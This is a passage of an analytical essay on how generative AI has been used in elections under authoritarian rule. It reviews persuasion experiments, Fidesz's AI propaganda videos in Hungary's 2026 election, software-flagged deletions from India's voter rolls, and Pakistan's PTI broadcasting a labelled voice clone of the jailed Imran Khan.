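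Usually only one side speaks in these experiments, and in that respect they resemble an electoral autocracy more than a democracy. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. A ruler who controls the press can keep corrections from reaching people, though some of the effect might fade even without them. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, about six-sevenths of the persuasive effect disappeared within months, although the researchers did not try to change people's minds back.

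Getting voters' attention is the larger problem for a ruler. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay 2025) makes this problem central to its case that observers have overestimated AI's influence on elections. People see far more content than they can take in, and they come to an election with loyalties that often formed early in life. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections as zero. They consider disenfranchisement, intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists more serious threats than better content. They focus on broadly democratic countries and leave open how far the argument applies to autocracies.

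The 2026 results weaken Simon and Altay's claim that people usually adjust their views only slightly and seldom for long. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 48 per cent of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to their AI, and that a small effect lasted for months. The poor results of advertising are also no longer an upper limit for AI persuasion. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Simon now accepts that AI persuades, and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part.

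Their claims about attention have held up much better. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) considered the cost of reaching voters as well as the chance of convincing them. By their estimate, which Simon quotes, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. The saving is between a quarter and a half because AI does little to make people cheaper to reach. If persuasion becomes only that much cheaper, rulers have limited reason to replace fraud or bribery with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large laboratory effects have not appeared in the real world at all. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Such effects would be hard to detect even if they existed,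 so the lack of observed effects is only moderate evidence against them.

The largest effects came from long exchanges with people who had agreed to talk. An incumbent who controls television can easily reach people, but only with one-way messages. A government could put a chatbot in an app that people have to use for pensions or permits, but they would be asking about those services. The 1-point effect of covert persuasion is therefore a better guide to the chatbot's likely influence than the 21-point effect.

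## How AI has been used in elections under authoritarian rule

Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 is a well-documented case of a ruling party trying to win votes with generative AI. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed since 2010 with a small Christian Democratic ally, KDNP. Its challenger was a new party, Respect and Freedom (TISZA), led by Péter Magyar, who had broken with the Fidesz camp in 2024. The European Parliament, like V-Dem, called Hungary an electoral autocracy. The regime was competitive in Schedler's sense because Orbán could lose the election, as he did.

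### Which links of the chain were damaged

The damage occurred in the months before the vote. In their *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR) and two parliamentary delegations rated voting positively in 99 per cent of the polling stations visited and approved of virtually every count. Candidates campaigned freely, and voters had a genuine choice.

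Free demand, the link concerning how voters form their preferences, was much weaker. On the main public television channel, the government received about 43 per cent of news airtime and Fidesz another 22 per cent, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. TISZA received 29 per cent, and its coverage was mostly negative. Orbán's letters to voters on official letterhead mirrored his party's campaign on the war in Ukraine. Parliament had abolished the cap on campaign spending in June 2025. The *Citizen Election Report*, by Political Capital and five other Hungarian civil society groups, adds that the government sent party messages to email addresses from a database created for COVID-19 information.

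Redistricting damaged the election's integrity before anyone voted. In 2024, Hungary's parliament redrew more than a third of the 106 single-member constituencies without an independent body, and Budapest, where the opposition is strong, lost two of its 18 seats. Insulation and inclusion also suffered some damage. ODIHR received credible reports of vote buying and of pressure on voters who depended on public work schemes, many of them Roma. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union heard of about 150 people, again mainly Roma, who had been put on the register of minority voters without their knowledge or consent. Voters on that register can't vote for a party list.

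### What Fidesz and its allies made with AI

Fidesz had dominated social media through paid advertising. Google announced in 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU, and Meta, which owns Facebook, stopped in October 2025. According to the citizens' report, Fidesz turned instead to organised groups of supporters who shared and commented on demand, networks of fake profiles, a much larger volume of posts, and emotional AI-generated videos. Fidesz substituted these tactics when an old tool became unavailable, much as reform had pushed Mexico's PRI away from fraud.

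The adverts didn't disappear either. Meta's filters often failed to recognise AI videos as political, or did so only after the adverts had run. Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Influence*, traced the main videos and counted how often people had played them:

| What the video showed | Published by | Date | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon about TISZA's alleged domestic plans | National Resistance Movement | October 2025 | 28 million |
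| Magyar in a straitjacket, muttering | National Resistance Movement | October 2025 | 7.4 million |
| Magyar and a party colleague dragging a young man off to the army | National Resistance Movement | October 2025 | 10 million |
| The president of the European Commission telling Magyar where to drive | Hungarian government | November 2025 | 9.2 million |
| A "TISZA Santa Claus" bringing a family harmful gifts | National Resistance Movement | December 2025 | 17 million |
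| The Commission president phoning Magyar with instructions | Orbán, then the National Resistance Movement | February 2026 | 5.5 million |
| A girl waiting for her father, whose captors execute him in a war | Fidesz and its Budapest branch | February 2026 | 1.5 million |

The National Resistance Movement is a government proxy that does not disclose its funding. Its 28 million plays overstate its audience, because Hungary has only 8.1 million registered voters and many of the plays must be repeats. A better measure is the reach of the adverts for the Santa Claus video, which was at least 1.9 million different users, equal to almost a quarter of the electorate.

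Two Facebook pages of unknown origin, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", ran 473 adverts between them, all aimed at the constituency of the justice minister, Bence Tuzson. Four of their AI-generated war videos got between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each, in a constituency with about 76,000 voters.

Only some of this material was meant to deceive viewers about its origin. In October 2025, Orbán's campaign chief posted a video in which Magyar appeared to make remarks about pension cuts that had actually come from other people linked to TISZA, and Magyar announced a criminal complaint. But Orbán labelled the phone call as AI-generated, Fidesz labelled the execution, and nobody could mistake the cartoon for a recording. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of India and Taiwan, argues that concern about deceptive deepfakes has obscured a much wider range of political uses. The Hungarian examples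 support this argument, since a labelled video can still suggest that the opposition would send people's fathers to die in Ukraine.

Fidesz's allies also used AI to produce text. Krekó, Demény and colleagues report in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that pro-government media circulated an AI-written "TISZA programme" whose invented promises included a tax on pets. A court ruled that claims about TISZA's austerity plans were false, but a tabloid about the alleged plans still went to every household. AI made the programme cheap to write, but delivering the tabloid nationwide took money and a distribution network.

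Russian networks contributed less. A bot network known as Matryoshka spread disinformation about tension between Hungary and Ukraine, and anonymous TikTok accounts posted AI videos attacking the opposition. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, concludes that the most pervasive manipulation was domestic. TikTok's removals fit that conclusion. In February 2026, TikTok reported taking down a network of 107 accounts, based in Hungary, that criticised TISZA and had 37,070 followers. It also removed a network of 45 accounts, based in Ukraine, that attacked Orbán and other European politicians and had slightly more followers.

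The opposition made little use of AI. TISZA used hardly any, while a news outlet linked to the Democratic Coalition, a small opposition party, published six realistic AI-generated videos in which Hungarians abroad laughed about voting for Orbán.

### Reach, turnout and result

Fidesz politicians posted twice as much as TISZA's, but TISZA's candidates reached two to three times as many people, according to Political Capital and its partners. They also report that, across almost 900 accounts between 20 January and election day, Fidesz politicians posted two to three times as much as TISZA's but got half as many interactions (likes, comments and shares). By either measure, the average TISZA post did about four to six times as well as the average Fidesz post. The posts with the most interactions each week were usually light-hearted personal videos with no explicit politics.

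The AI videos may still have found an audience, because the comparison covers politicians' posts, while a proxy organisation published most of the widely seen videos and paid to promote them. In a telephone poll of 1,000 adults in late March, 73 per cent said they had seen political videos that they believed to be AI-made or manipulated. The figure was 88 per cent among TISZA supporters and 53 per cent among Fidesz supporters. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer such videos, or recognised fewer of them. In the same poll, 37 per cent said they had once believed a video and later learned that it was fake. This figure excludes anyone who never found out.

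Turnout was a record 79.56 per cent. TISZA won 53.18 per cent of the party-list vote and Fidesz–KDNP 38.61 per cent, according to the election office's final figures in Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). TISZA's total rose to 141 of the 199 seats after officials counted postal, absentee and foreign votes, according to Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026). Orbán conceded on election night.

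Fidesz's own electoral system made its defeat much worse. The system favours whichever party comes first in the constituencies, and TISZA won 96 of the 106, so it took 71 per cent of the seats with 53 per cent of the vote. A ruler who writes rules to enlarge his victories risks a larger defeat if he loses, and no amount of AI content protects him from that.

### Why Fidesz lost

The most detailed explanations come from sources connected to Political Capital, a Budapest research institute that had long been critical of the Orbán government. Richárd Demény and Péter Krekó are analysts there. The institute also commissioned the poll and helped write the citizens' report, and Hispán's delegation drew on its work. Because these documents are not fully independent, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

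Living standards are the most obvious explanation. From 2023, Hungary had the highest inflation in the European Union, while growth stalled and public services deteriorated. In the theory of informational autocracy, such evidence is the hardest to counter with propaganda, because people know what they can afford without reading a newspaper. Demeny and Krekó (2026) reply in *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* that stagnation and poor services were not new, and that Fidesz had won in 2014, 2018 and 2022 by blaming others. But according to the citizens' report, most voters' living standards began to fall in the autumn of 2022, after the last of those victories, which weakens this argument.

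Voters unhappy with Orbán still needed someone to vote for. Earlier attempts to beat him had focused on getting fragmented opposition parties to cooperate. Magyar largely bypassed those parties, and several of them stood aside for TISZA in 2026. A poll in June 2025 found that Hungarians thought Magyar would make a more competent prime minister than Orbán, and that more of them expected a TISZA win than a Fidesz win. Fidesz was therefore already in trouble about four months before it turned to the AI videos in the table.

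Magyar also campaigned in person on an unusual scale. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a D-Hub publication with essays by Stefánia Kapronczay, Nóra Schultz and Máté Varga, counts visits to more than 700 towns and villages and over 2,500 local groups of supporters. The visits let TISZA reach voters without relying on the television channels that Fidesz controlled. D-Hub, which publishes a toolkit for campaigns against authoritarian rulers, calls Orbán's use of AI a flop and says the election was "won on foot". Organisers have an obvious reason to like that account, and nobody has compared the swing in places Magyar visited with the swing in similar places he didn't.

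The evidence that advance warnings work is also thin. Magyar repeatedly told supporters that smears were coming, sometimes using leaks from inside the government, so that people would recognise an attack when it arrived. The share of Hungarians who thought war was a danger fell from 46 per cent in 2025 to 29 per cent a year later, even though Fidesz campaigned on little else. This was a failure for the party's central message, but the polls don't separate people who had heard Magyar's warnings from people who hadn't, and Hungarians may have had other reasons to worry less about war.

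Krekó and colleagues cite public distaste for AI content, noting that 90 per cent of those polled called its use in politics entirely unacceptable. This is the least convincing of the explanations, because people can disapprove of a technique and still be influenced by it.

Demeny and Krekó claim that Fidesz misled itself. After 16 years of telling the country that Orbán was uniquely competent and the opposition weak, much of the governing camp had come to believe it. Fidesz's leaders therefore failed to see TISZA's appeal and kept repeating a message that persuaded only loyal voters. Farrell, Newman and Wallace had predicted this problem for autocrats in general.

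But some of Fidesz's actions suggest that it was not complacent. It redrew constituencies, abolished the spending cap and rebuilt its online operation. The unfavourable polls were also public. Even if its leaders knew they were behind, they might still have talked about war because they had no good economic record to campaign on. Evidence from inside the party, such as private polling or strategists' testimony, could settle the question, but Demeny and Krekó cite none.

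### What a defeat can't reveal

Orbán's defeat shows that everything Fidesz did, taken together, was not enough, but not that AI propaganda is ineffective. TISZA's lead was 14.6 percentage points. If the videos moved 2 per cent of voters from TISZA to Fidesz, the lead without them would have been 18.6 points. If they moved 2 per cent from Fidesz to TISZA, it would have been 10.6 points. The official result is the same in both cases, which is the problem of observation that Schedler described.

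Comparing Hungary with countries where rulers use less AI wouldn't help much either, since a ruler who expects to lose has more reason to try every tactic, including AI. Effects of this size can matter even in a landslide. TISZA won only eight seats more than the 133 it needed to change the constitution, the lead changed in three constituencies as the last votes were counted, and one was close enough to require a recount.

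### How politicians in six countries adopted generative AI

There is more evidence in the wider research about why rulers use AI than about what they gain from it. In *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) studied how political elites had adopted the technology in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, which they describe as weakening democracies. They conducted 93 long, loosely structured interviews and sorted the answers by theme.

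Local political, economic and social conditions shaped adoption more than AI's technical capacities did. Elites fitted the new tools into the kinds of propaganda they already produced, including crudely edited clips, bots, deepfakes and cloned voices, in a mix that varied by country. Hungary's campaign fits this finding well, because an advertising ban, a friendly proxy organisation and an established story about war determined what Fidesz made with AI. Interviews can't show whether the propaganda changed any votes, but they suggest that a forecast based only on the newest model's capabilities will miss much of what decides how rulers use it.

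### India's voter rolls

AI has also been used for purposes other than propaganda. The Election Commission of India used software to help decide who could vote when it revised the country's electoral rolls in 2025 and 2026. India's inclusion here is debatable. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, but the Indian government rejects the label, Freedom House rates the country "partly free", and governing parties there regularly lose elections.

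The Star's *India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness* (2026) reports that India's revision of its voter rolls removed more than 52 million names, about a tenth of all voters, across 12 states and one territory. Most belonged to people who had died or moved. The dispute is over names that software flagged for "logical discrepancies", above all in West Bengal, which voted in April 2026. The software compared current records with the 2002 roll and flagged spelling differences in names. It also checked the family links that voters had given to someone on the old roll. The state broadcaster News On AIR's *Massive Irregularities Found in 2002 West Bengal Voter List During SIR* (2025) reported that the father's name was wrong or mismatched for 8.5 million voters.

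The Siasat Daily's *West Bengal SIR* reports that Commission officials say such checks catch fake voters who attach themselves to unrelated families. But so many people were flagged that fraud seems unlikely to explain most cases. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative outlet, found that untested software, which came without written instructions, had flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, or 41 per cent of voters in the latter state. The Commission puts the West Bengal figure at 9.4 million. According to Prabal's *Election Commission makes rare admission of technical glitch in West Bengal*, published in a newspaper linked to the opposition Congress party, the Commission also admitted that a glitch had wrongly flagged voters whom local staff had already matched to the old roll.

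Officials had to send flagged voters a notice and hold a hearing before removing them. But The Reporters' Collective reports that local officials facing impossible deadlines printed the notices in bulk and signed them without considering each case. About 9 million names were removed from the rolls in West Bengal, including 2.71 million after rulings on flagged cases, according to Tabla's *West Bengal Voter Roll Revision Triggers Political Storm*. Those 2.71 million people are about 3.5 per cent of the state's voters, enough to decide a close election if they were eligible and leaned one way.

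Intent is much harder to establish. Article 14's *In West Bengal, Errors, Opacity & A Skew Against Muslim Voters* alleges that the process worked against Muslims, and quotes the home minister, Amit Shah, telling parliament that his party meant to "detect, delete and deport". But the software flagged a far larger share of voters in Madhya Pradesh, which Shah's party governs, than in West Bengal, which a rival party governed, so the flags alone don't appear to have targeted opposition states. Bias could still have entered at the hearings, or arisen by accident, since a test for consistent spelling will catch more people in communities whose names officials spell in several ways.

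This may also have involved little AI. The Star refers to an "AI-based algorithm", but comparing names across two lists is an old technique, and nothing in these reports suggests that it needed a recent advance. According to The Reporters' Collective, the Commission didn't use its existing software for finding duplicates during an earlier revision in Bihar. West Bengal is better evidence about automation in general than about AI. Software chose the suspects and reduced officials to signing forms, much as theorists of AI-assisted power expect. Yet the officials still had to sign, and some told journalists what they had done.

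### A jailed candidate's voice

Opposition parties can use AI to get around rulers' restrictions. In December 2023, Pakistan, another country that V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, was preparing for an election while the former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison. The authorities had made it very hard for his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), to hold rallies, so the party held one online. Khan passed notes to the party through his lawyers, staff turned them into a speech in his style, and software from ElevenLabs read it in a clone of his voice. The party played about four minutes of it over old footage of Khan, with a caption that identified the voice as AI.

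The clone deceived nobody and gave voters a message that Khan had approved. It restored a little of the free demand that his imprisonment had removed, the same link that Fidesz's videos were meant to distort. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, recorded disruption to social media across Pakistan during the broadcast. Whoever was responsible, one would expect a government to block platforms when its opponents can produce messages cheaply but still need a channel to reach voters.

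AI could not remove the other restrictions on PTI. Khan was barred from standing, and in January 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a decision that took away the party's election symbol, a cricket bat, which many voters who can't read rely on to find PTI on the ballot, so its candidates had to run as independents. They won more seats than any party in February 2024, and PTI released a victory speech in Khan's cloned voice. But two rival parties formed the government, and Khan stayed in prison.
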